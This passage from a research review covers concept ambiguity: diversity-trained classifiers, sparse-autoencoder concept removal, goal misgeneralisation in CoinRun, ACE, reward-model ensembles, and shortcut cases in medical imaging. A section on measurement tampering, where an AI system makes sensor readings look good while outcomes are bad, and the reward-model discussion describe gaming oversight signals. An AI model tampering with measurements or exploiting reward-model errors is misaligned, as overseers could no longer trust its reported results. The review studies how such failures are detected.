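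δ(h) = ∇g1(h) · ∇g2(h),

where h is the list of features and g1 and g2 are the scores that the two classifiers give their top class. For linear classifiers the gradient is just the list of weights. A ground rule with weights (1, 0) and an animal rule with weights (0, 1) have a penalty of zero, while two copies of the ground rule have a penalty of 1. Unlike DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, this method needs no unlabelled target data.

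Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on photographs of six activities, each shown in only one kind of place in the training data. For example, the climbers are on rock in training and on ice in the test. They point out that the labels could just as well have been meant for recognising places. They trained 64 small classifiers on frozen features from a ResNet-50. The penalty raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the best classifier's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%.

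The gains are small, and finding the best classifier required test labels. Two simpler penalties that don't compare classifiers with each other also produced a best classifier with 67.0%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that diversity helped.

The evidence is stronger on the four-picture collages, where these classifiers worked directly from pixels. With 96 classifiers, the best ones reached 84.7% on the house number, 71.7% on the clothing and 61.7% on the CIFAR-10 object. Each figure is five to ten percentage points higher than DivDis achieved with four heads. Lee and colleagues had compared DivDis with the results for only 16 classifiers.

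So many classifiers are needed because the penalty has a loophole. Suppose one classifier uses the greenness of the left half of the ground and another uses the right half. Their gradients have no pixels in common, so the penalty is zero, but they give the same answer on almost every photograph. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, reduce this problem by learning from unlabelled images how natural pictures vary, then penalising any classifier whose gradient points in a direction in which they do not vary. The two halves of the ground usually change colour together, so a classifier that depends on only one half now incurs a penalty.

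The table shows the best classifier's percentage accuracy on each of the three harder pictures. The last row shows accuracy after each classifier trains further, without the penalties, on the pixels it relies on most.

| Training | Classifiers | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty alone | 1,024 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| With natural variation | 8 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
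| With natural variation and further training | 8 | 90.9 | 81.4 | 67.4 |

These final figures are close to those of the same kind of network trained on each picture separately. The unlabelled images included the test set and covered every combination of the four pictures, so this version loses the earlier version's advantage of needing only source data.

Teney and colleagues also applied the 2022 method to Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from several hospitals. They froze a network already trained on the source hospitals and trained 12 new linear classifiers on its features. Ordinary retraining gave 68.4% accuracy at the new hospital. The best of the 12 classifiers reached 74.6% with the gradient penalty alone and 82.5% with the full method. The frozen network had therefore computed useful features that its original final layer did not use.

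As before, they used test labels to pick the best classifier, and accuracy on the source hospitals did not predict which classifier would be best. But labels for 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to choose well. The result does not show that the method separates rival concepts, because the shift between hospitals resembles a change of camera.

Another reason the network has to stay frozen is that training could copy the ground feature into several channels, and each classifier could use a different copy. The gradients would then be at right angles even though every classifier still relied on the ground.

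Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of classifiers that fit the source labels under these constraints could measure how ambiguous the data are. This would be a useful warning because it needs no target labels. However, they successfully trained up to 24 classifiers on the collages, which contain only four planted concepts, and each classifier relied on a smaller piece of the image as the number of classifiers grew. The count may reflect how finely the method divides the features more than how many concepts a person would recognise. They leave a proper test of this measure to future work.

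### Candidates named in words

A person still has to interpret a direction or a gradient. Language models can instead propose candidate concepts that already have names. *UNMASK* gives a language model training texts without their labels, so that its proposals can't simply follow the label, and then turns the proposals into small programs.

CivilComments, the set of online comments, allows a rough check of coverage because its creators marked mentions of eight identity groups. *UNMASK* kept ten patterns, which covered six of the groups but missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with a label returned only insults in its top ten and found none of the groups.

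The language model's proposals were not enough by themselves. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from unfiltered proposals gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.1%, compared with 71.8% for the full method. Using single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2%.

*UNMASK* can also reject a candidate that merely expresses the intended concept. In two sets of film reviews, some words, such as those expressing praise or blame, were strongly associated with the label. Removing such a word while keeping the meaning changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, so the method reported no shortcuts. This test used only one model and one random seed.

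For images, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The method splits the weights of CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 components and describes each with five concepts. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to "background" or "location", and the method switches off every component rated 3 or higher. This is meant to make CLIP rely less on the background when it classifies the Waterbirds photographs. A person chose the background as the unwanted concept in advance. To detect an ambiguity that nobody had thought of, the language model would have to propose "background" itself.

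Named candidates are also limited to concepts the method can express. *UNMASK* can only find patterns that a short program can test, so it cannot detect shortcuts based on topic or style.

### Removing an unwanted concept

Once we have identified a concept in a network's features, we can remove it and see what the classifier does without it. The individual numbers in a network's activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each list of activations h as a sum of a few contributions from a large dictionary:

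h ≈ Σ f_i·d_i,

where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly it is present. Subtracting f_i·d_i removes feature i and leaves the others in place.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes SHIFT, a method in which people inspect the features and remove those they judge irrelevant to the task. SHIFT worked significantly better than removing individual neurons, even though the neuron method had what the paper calls an unfair advantage. Because people judge what each feature means, SHIFT does not depend on source examples that break the correlation.

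*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version. The method first trains a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's activations, using data in which an unintended signal correlates with profession. It then trains a second probe to predict the unintended signal, zeroes the sparse features that contribute most to this probe, retrains the profession classifier, and measures its accuracy on balanced data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that removing features this way improved biased classifiers built on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

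The automated version needs examples in which the unintended signal occurs without the intended label, or the reverse. If we trained a probe for grass only on the cow and camel photographs, its training labels would be identical to those for cows, and it might detect cows instead of grass. But we could train it on any other collection that shows grass with and without cows, which is much easier to find than a labelled set of cows on sand.

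Removing a concept could also help flag ambiguous inputs. As with MaskTune, we could keep the classifiers from before and after the removal and flag the photographs on which they disagree. Removing features instead of pixels might separate colour from shape. The profession experiments measured accuracy, so we can't infer from them how reliable such flags would be.

A single feature may represent only part of a concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed single features in an aircraft classifier. The logit for the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average when a feature was removed everywhere in the image, and by 0.007 when it was removed only where it was strongest. Blurring parts of the image had a much larger effect. The classifier's evidence was apparently spread over many features, so removing one feature labelled "grass" might still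 leave enough information about the ground for the classifier to use.

A probe can find a feature that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes decodable features from used ones by removing the features that a probe reads, the features to which the model's output is most sensitive, and an equal number of random features. An unused feature is still valuable as a candidate concept. If the classifier ignores the animal, for example, the animal feature is the one we hope to find. We need the removal test only to determine which concept the classifier has learned.

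### When a probe follows a correlated concept

A probe for "animal" may itself have learned something else. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with 148 concepts and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For each concept, such as "horse", they did the following:

1. Train a linear probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Collect 50 other images that contain no horse but that the probe classifies as horses.
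3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

The first kind of probe averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second kind's training data contained no horses, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a probe detects the concept it is named after.

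The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. That is plausible, but the way they chose the images probably accounts for some of the similarity. The false positives are images that score highly along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained to recognise them will tend to recover that direction. This would happen even if the first probe's direction matched the network's best available horse feature and a few cows also activated that feature.

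The small training sets make the problem worse. The network produces far more activations per image than there are training images (100), and all 148 probes fitted their training data perfectly. Many other directions would have fitted too, so the training data were themselves ambiguous. Probes that ignored where in the image a concept appeared, or that took its location into account during training, generally matched the intended concepts better.

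A misnamed probe does the most harm to an ambiguity detector when it tracks the rival concept. If the probe called "animal" actually tracks the ground, it will agree with the ground-based rule on an image of a cow on sand, and we might wrongly conclude that the two concepts never conflict. We can check for this with such an image from any source, but only if we have already considered that the probe might confuse the animal with the ground.

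### Concepts that the representation lacks or merges

If the pretrained features contain no information about the animal, every readout that fits the source data will classify a cow on sand as a camel, so we can't use disagreement between readouts to detect the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues' bound does not account for this missing information. It compares their classifier with the best linear classifier on the same features, so a bound of zero would mean only that no other linear classifier on those features does better.

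Merging two concepts has a different effect. Suppose the network provides only one number, the sum of the ground and the animal. A cow on grass gets 2, a camel on sand gets −2, and both a cow on sand and a camel on grass get 0. A readout with a threshold of 1 labels both conflicting photographs camels, and one with a threshold of −1 labels both cows. These readouts fit the source but disagree on the two photographs, so we correctly flag the photographs as ambiguous. But no readout can give the two photographs different labels, so every readout gets one of them wrong, however many target labels we collect. To resolve the ambiguity, we would have to change the features.

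Someone with labelled examples of a concept can use a probe to test whether a pretrained representation lacks it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that a probe will have poor accuracy if the concept is not linearly available, but that a probe that follows a correlated concept can score well. This test does not help with a concept that nobody has named. Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network also matters for DivDis and D-BAT.

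*UNMASK* found six of eight identity groups, but this is a small test of coverage, limited to text and one list of concepts. A fuller test would begin with a large set of images that people have labelled for many concepts. For each pair of concepts, we would first check whether the pretrained features can distinguish them when they vary independently, to identify concepts that the representation lacks or merges. We would then train on images in which the two concepts always match and count how often the method proposes both, to identify concepts that the representation contains but the search fails to find.

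## Ambiguity in rewards, agents and oversight signals

The cow and camel classifier labels the photographs it is given, so its answers don't affect how often it sees a cow on sand. A *reinforcement learning* agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high *reward*, a numerical score for what happens. Its actions determine which situations it meets next. If two reward functions agree throughout training but differ in situations the agent could reach later, the mix rate depends on what the agent does.

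Optimisation can also make disputed inputs more common. Suppose a program generates several answers to a question and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest, and the function overrates 1% of answers by enough that any of them would win. The program would then keep an overrated answer about 15% of the time when choosing from 16 random answers, and about 63% of the time when choosing from 100. A mix rate measured on random answers would therefore be far too low for the answers that people see.

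### Reach the coin or go right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

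The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. It also calculates how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible and could only be hit by accident. The trained agents missed it slightly less often than this, so the coin may have had a little influence on them.

"Go right" was also ambiguous. The agent consisted of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic had learned to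 value the wall. Comparing the two would reveal their conflict at the wall, but not the more important conflict with the intended goal of getting the coin, because neither had learned to value the coin.

Another experiment tested whether agents would follow colour or shape. The agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" equally well, so we cannot tell from it whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

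Langosco and colleagues compare this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Some reward functions can't be told apart this way because they always favour the same actions, as when one is double the other. Others favour different actions in some situations, but nobody has observed those situations. Only this second kind of uncertainty corresponds to concept ambiguity.

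### Training levels that separate the goals

A few exceptions in the training data can resolve ambiguity about whether the reward depends on an object or its usual location. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level also taught agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where cheese replaced the coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location unless it was placed across quite a large region during training.

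*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may not learn the true goal when few training levels distinguish it from a proxy, such as "go to the corner". Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, the agent may therefore still pursue the proxy whenever α ≤ ε.

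Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. An adversary searches for these levels while the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. An agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. With α at 1% and ε at 2%, ordinary training could produce an agent that fails on every separating level, whereas regret-based training would limit the average loss to 2%, even if every deployment level separated the goals.

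The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions on three maze tasks. In two tasks, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. The best regret-based method, which could edit levels and was given the highest achievable reward on each, worked on all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But on a task with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that reward from past attempts.

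This approach can find ambiguous levels before deployment, but it needs the true reward on those levels and a way to reach them. When the training mixture had no separating levels, it worked only if the edits could create some. Like Group DRO for classifiers, it makes better use of exceptions but still needs them.

### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the version without exceptions. Their ACE agent received no reward from the game on levels with moved coins. It worked as follows:

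1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations earn a reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. Use ACE to produce two reward functions that fit the training rewards but differ on the new images. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
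4. Show a person an image that each function scores highly, and ask which shows the intended goal.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as the reward.

A "prudent" version skips step 4 and maximises the average of the two functions. The agents were tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels on which it reached the coin |
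|---|---|
| Fixed routine of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The fixed routine's high score shows how often an agent reaches the coin by accident. The standard agent beat the routine by less than four percentage points, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and pits. The ACE agent beat the routine by 16 points. In one example, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

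Exploration probably worked here because an agent that moves right often passes the coin. If the coins had all been behind the starting point, the same exploration might never have reached one, and ACE would have had no examples on which the two rewards differed.

The prudent agent could improve without a human choosing between the goals because it can often reach both the coin and the end of the level. Averaging would not help if reaching one goal ruled out reaching the other. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, if touching either object ended the level, each would earn half a point and the agent would have no reason to prefer one.

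The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", or its abstract, which states that ACE solves the CoinRun challenge with no new reward information in the new environment. The game gave no reward on the new levels, but the person's choice in step 4 supplied one bit of information about the reward, which the unlabelled images could not have supplied. Armstrong and colleagues say that a later agent will be able to make this choice itself, but it could do so only by assuming in advance which goals people tend to have.

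The ACE agent trained on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent did not. A useful control would be a standard agent given the same extra training with "go right" as its reward. The ACE agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels, and without the score of an agent trained on the moved-coin levels with the true reward, we cannot tell whether these failures came from a poor reward function or from difficult levels. The paper covers only one game, and other researchers could not repeat the work from its description of the algorithm, which it calls proprietary. The results are still good evidence that ACE can turn a confounded reward into two goals that a person can recognise.

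The Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) made the result sound more autonomous than it was. It describes ACE as testing which objective best accounts for the new data, and doesn't mention the human choice. That test could not have singled out the coin, because both objectives fit the data. The article also describes the fixed routine as random actions. A random agent would probably reach far fewer coins, so an agent that beat it by four points would be much less capable than the standard agent.

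### Whether an uncertain agent asks for help in time

An agent could ask for help when it becomes uncertain, instead of working out the possible goals in advance. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an "expert" agent on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help on a new level, the expert chose its next action.

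The researchers tried five ways of deciding when to ask, all based on the agent's action probabilities. For example, the agent could ask when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They compared the methods at equal rates of asking, since an agent that always asked would play as well as the expert.

All five methods did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. We should expect this from an agent that has learned to go right. Near the coin, it can still go right, so it is confident, just as a classifier that relies on the ground is confident about a cow on sand. It becomes uncertain only at the wall, where it can go no further.

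Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a compact region around the training observations and flags anything outside it. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on raw images, where the coin takes up few pixels. But asking the expert for help at random times did about as well as the novelty detector and significantly better than the five methods based on action probabilities. Random requests probably helped because many came early, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. The detector's requests were not correlated with the coin appearing in the middle of a level.

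To find out what was missing, the researchers trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. These policies could not be used in deployment, but they indicate how much information each kind of input contains. The policy that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when there was none, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both policies did much better than requesting help at random.

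Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. This is plausible, since the agent had never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The evidence is indirect, though, because the features might contain a weak coin signal that the second policy did not use once ledges worked well. A probe trained to detect the coin from the features would test this more directly. If the features do not represent the coin, no uncertainty measure based on them can respond to it.

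The expert's help in this experiment was also limited to supplying an action. Because the expert did not explain the goal, the agent would need help again on the next level. By contrast, one answer about which reward is correct, as in step 4 of the ACE method, applies to every later level.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including games, grid mazes and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Scores based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

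We can learn little about ambiguous goals from these results. In this version of CoinRun, the test levels are harder than the training levels, but the coin does not move, so the levels do not separate two goals. An agent may then need help because it lacks skill, even if its goal is correct.

Danesh and colleagues' method for choosing when an agent should ask for help would also be better suited to agents that lack skill. They train a deliberately weak agent on a small number of tasks, let the original agent act as its expert, and select the rule for asking that works best for this pair. The weak agent fails because it is incompetent, whereas an agent that runs past the coin is competent and confident, so a rule that works for the weak agent could easily be wrong for it.

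### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward function for a good answer. They instead train a *reward model* on pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. In the usual version, the model gives answers A and B scores r(A) and r(B), and predicts that people prefer A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Developers train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the preferred answer in every pair was both more accurate and longer, the comparisons do not determine which quality the reward model should score. If the reward model had learned to reward length, training the language model would produce long, inaccurate answers, which would reveal the difference.

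One way to look for such ambiguity is to train several reward models and check where they disagree. We have to compare the differences between scores, because adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a question does not change the formula's result. For example, one model might score two answers 3 and 1 while another scores them 8 and 6. The models' scores for each answer are 5 points apart, but both models score the first answer 2 points higher than the second, so they agree completely about the preference.

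An ensemble can also make optimisation more cautious. Suppose three models, adjusted to the same scale, score one answer 9, 8 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 2). Training on the minimum therefore favours the second answer, which no model scores below 5.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that cautiously combining reward models in an ensemble reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, compared two ways of making the models differ. Varying the *fine-tuning seed* changes the randomness in training on human preferences but starts every model from the same pretrained network, while varying the *pretraining seed* gives each model a separately pretrained network. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, but they did not eliminate the exploitation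 of reward-model errors, because their members shared some of those errors.

As with classifiers, reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed tend to share a shortcut. Pretraining them separately varies their features, but the preference data still contain the same correlation. If all three models in an ensemble reward length, they might give a long, inaccurate answer scores of 9, 9 and 8. Taking the minimum still gives 8, so the ensemble offers no protection against this error.

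Training reward models to disagree, as DivDis or ACE does with classifiers, might uncover a hidden preference for length. But these methods need unlabelled answers on which length and accuracy conflict, and the language model's answers change as it learns to earn higher scores. Reward models trained to disagree on its early answers might agree on later errors, so developers would probably have to retrain them as the answers changed.

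### When measurements stop matching outcomes

People who supervise an AI system often judge its work by measurements, such as readings from several sensors that show whether an object is still in place. *Measurement tampering* means making the measurements look good when the outcome is bad. If all the labelled data come from trusted cases in which the measurements are accurate, the concepts "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" fit the data equally well. They differ only on untrusted cases where tampering occurred.

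Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on this problem in 2025. The task was to separate real positives from fake positives, which are bad outcomes with good measurements. They used two datasets from an existing benchmark, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and language models of about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The trusted cases served as labelled source data. The untrusted cases, about 10% of which were fake positives, served as unlabelled target data.

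In these datasets, tampering never occurs when the outcome is really good, so the conflict can go only one way. The researchers therefore trained ACE on only one disagreement group, in which one head predicts a bad outcome and the other predicts good measurements. Whenever the two disagree, the head that predicts a bad outcome represents the true outcome. Choosing this head requires no labels because the researchers already know how tampering relates to the outcome. We have no such knowledge for cows and camels, where a conflict can go either way.

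A probe trained to recognise untrusted cases whose measurements contradict one another performed best on both datasets. Its AUROC, averaged over eight random seeds, was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within one percentage point of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it substantially outperformed two baselines, one trained only on trusted cases and one that predicts whether all the measurements will look good. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

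The probe has an advantage when tampering is incomplete, because some measurements then contradict others. ACE and DivDis did not use the separate measurements and treated the untrusted cases as unlabelled. Daniels and colleagues suggest that their approach could therefore be useful if a more sophisticated system left no such contradictions, but they did not test the methods on data without them.

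They also caution against comparing their numbers with earlier ones. The same probe had scored 0.95 and 0.86 in the benchmark's original tests, and they suspect the gap comes from differences in how the underlying models were trained. On Generated Stories, the probe improved by about 10 percentage points between the two tests, so the training of the underlying model may matter as much as the choice of detector. For ACE and DivDis, the untrusted cases were also harder in general than the trusted ones.

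A probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apparently good outcomes are fake, and that the probe's scores for real and fake outcomes follow normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUROC of 0.985, a threshold that catches 95 of the fakes would also flag about 70 of the 900 real successes. With an AUROC of 0.961, catching the same number of fakes would mean flagging about 180 real successes, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

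## Evidence from medical and other field data

Researchers arranged the confounding in Waterbirds-CC, the joined images and CoinRun, but hospitals produce confounded data without anyone planning it, because staff treat, scan and record patients differently depending on what they think is wrong.

### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a thin tube that shows up on an X-ray. A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax could therefore rely on either the collapsed lung or the tube. Lee and colleagues cite this case as a motivation for DivDis.

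Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem by auditing the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the images it got wrong and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one.

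The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, because a pneumothorax without a drain may be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence from CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, in which drains are not equally common in men and women. Classifiers trained on the natural mix of images showed a significant difference in performance between the sexes (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). A smaller difference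 may remain, but drains seem to explain much of the original one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically. They grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's features and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. This difference would have given a radiologist a strong hint of the problem, but the method needs labels to count the errors. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it did not separate the kinds of case the researchers already knew were difficult.

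A rule based on drains alone would miss a fifth of the test cases, so the drain is not a complete spurious correlation. It may also not be a clear case of concept ambiguity. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in ChestX-ray14 come from radiology reports and that some images taken after treatment have positive labels. If the lung has re-expanded in such an image, the drain predicts the label better than the lung does.

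*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls this kind of problem a structural failure and gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate classifier on the source data has to use the ink. In such cases, the intended rule fits the source labels less well than the shortcut. Training several predictors to fit those labels as closely as possible could then exclude the intended rule, however much the predictors disagree.

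### COVID-19 radiographs

Confounding was much closer to complete in the data for early COVID-19 classifiers. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on two datasets. One combined 408 positive images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the negative images of ChestX-ray14, which come from a single American hospital. The other combined positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. The researchers tested each network on new images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other,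 a loss of 47% and 60%, respectively, of the networks' advantage over chance.

The researchers first looked for other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, and so did networks tested on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The researchers then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image borders, arrows and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. A second kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, changed the lungs but often the markers too.

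Finally, they edited the images, in one case swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network also used other features. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex even in X-rays from new hospitals. If most infected patients at both hospitals were men, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They may be right, but an AUROC can't be split cleanly between real signs and shortcuts, because a network can use both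 the lungs and a marker in the same image.

According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models and found that architecture mattered little compared with the data. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. This would break the link between hospital and diagnosis, just as photographs of cows on sand break the link between animal and background. A disagreement-based detector would also need such images among its unlabelled data.

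### Models that differ only under stress

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. They trained models that differed only in small choices such as the random seed, then compared them on *stress tests*, which check particular behaviours that ordinary validation does not cover. A stress test can compare subgroups, use data that differ from the source in a chosen way, or edit an input to check whether the prediction changes. If all the models get worse by the same amount, the source data may be a poor match for the new conditions, but if the models diverge, the source data did not determine how they should behave.

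Ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina were tested on a type of camera absent from the training data. Their AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

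The evidence is weaker for ten models that classify skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than expected by chance in one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but four such tests would produce at least one result this extreme about 11% of the time by chance. D'Amour and colleagues present this result as exploratory.

The health records contain a clearer pair of rival concepts. A model used the records of 703,782 American patients to predict acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. It could rely on the patient's physiology or on how the hospital worked, since staff order extra blood tests at unusual hours when they are worried about a patient. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three architectures. On ordinary test data, their scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a normalised precision-recall measure.

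When the researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury, the scores fell and varied more. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions of the model that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary test data.

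Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the models' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured the correlation between how strongly each model associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and accuracy on the pronoun task barely predicted it.

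These differences between seeds don't necessarily contradict the evidence that simplicity bias leads every seed to the same shortcut. The rival signals in hospital records or ordinary text are probably closer in difficulty than a digit and a truck, and models can rely on the same signal to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues also expect that varying only the seed underestimates the problem, because the models still share most of their training choices.

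Disagreement between models does not show what kind of problem caused it. Pairs of ordinary ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of photographs from the standard ImageNet test set and on 50.9% of photographs of the same classes from ObjectNet, a dataset collected differently. The ObjectNet photographs could be ambiguous or just harder to classify. The same uncertainty applies to the new retinal camera, since that case closely resembles the unfamiliar camera in the cow and camel example.

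### Why a stress test needs a guess

A person must suspect that a model relies on the time of day before testing for it. A disagreement-based detector can work without anyone naming the rival concept first, although a person may have to work out afterwards what its predictors disagree about.

If the tester guesses the right signal, a stress test has two advantages over a detector. The tester can create conflicting inputs by editing records or images, whereas a detector has to find them in the target data. The test also measures how much a given model relies on the suspected signal. But passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Across the 100 versions of BERT trained to compare sentences, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues describe choosing tests that cover the likely failures as a major challenge that requires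 knowledge of the field.

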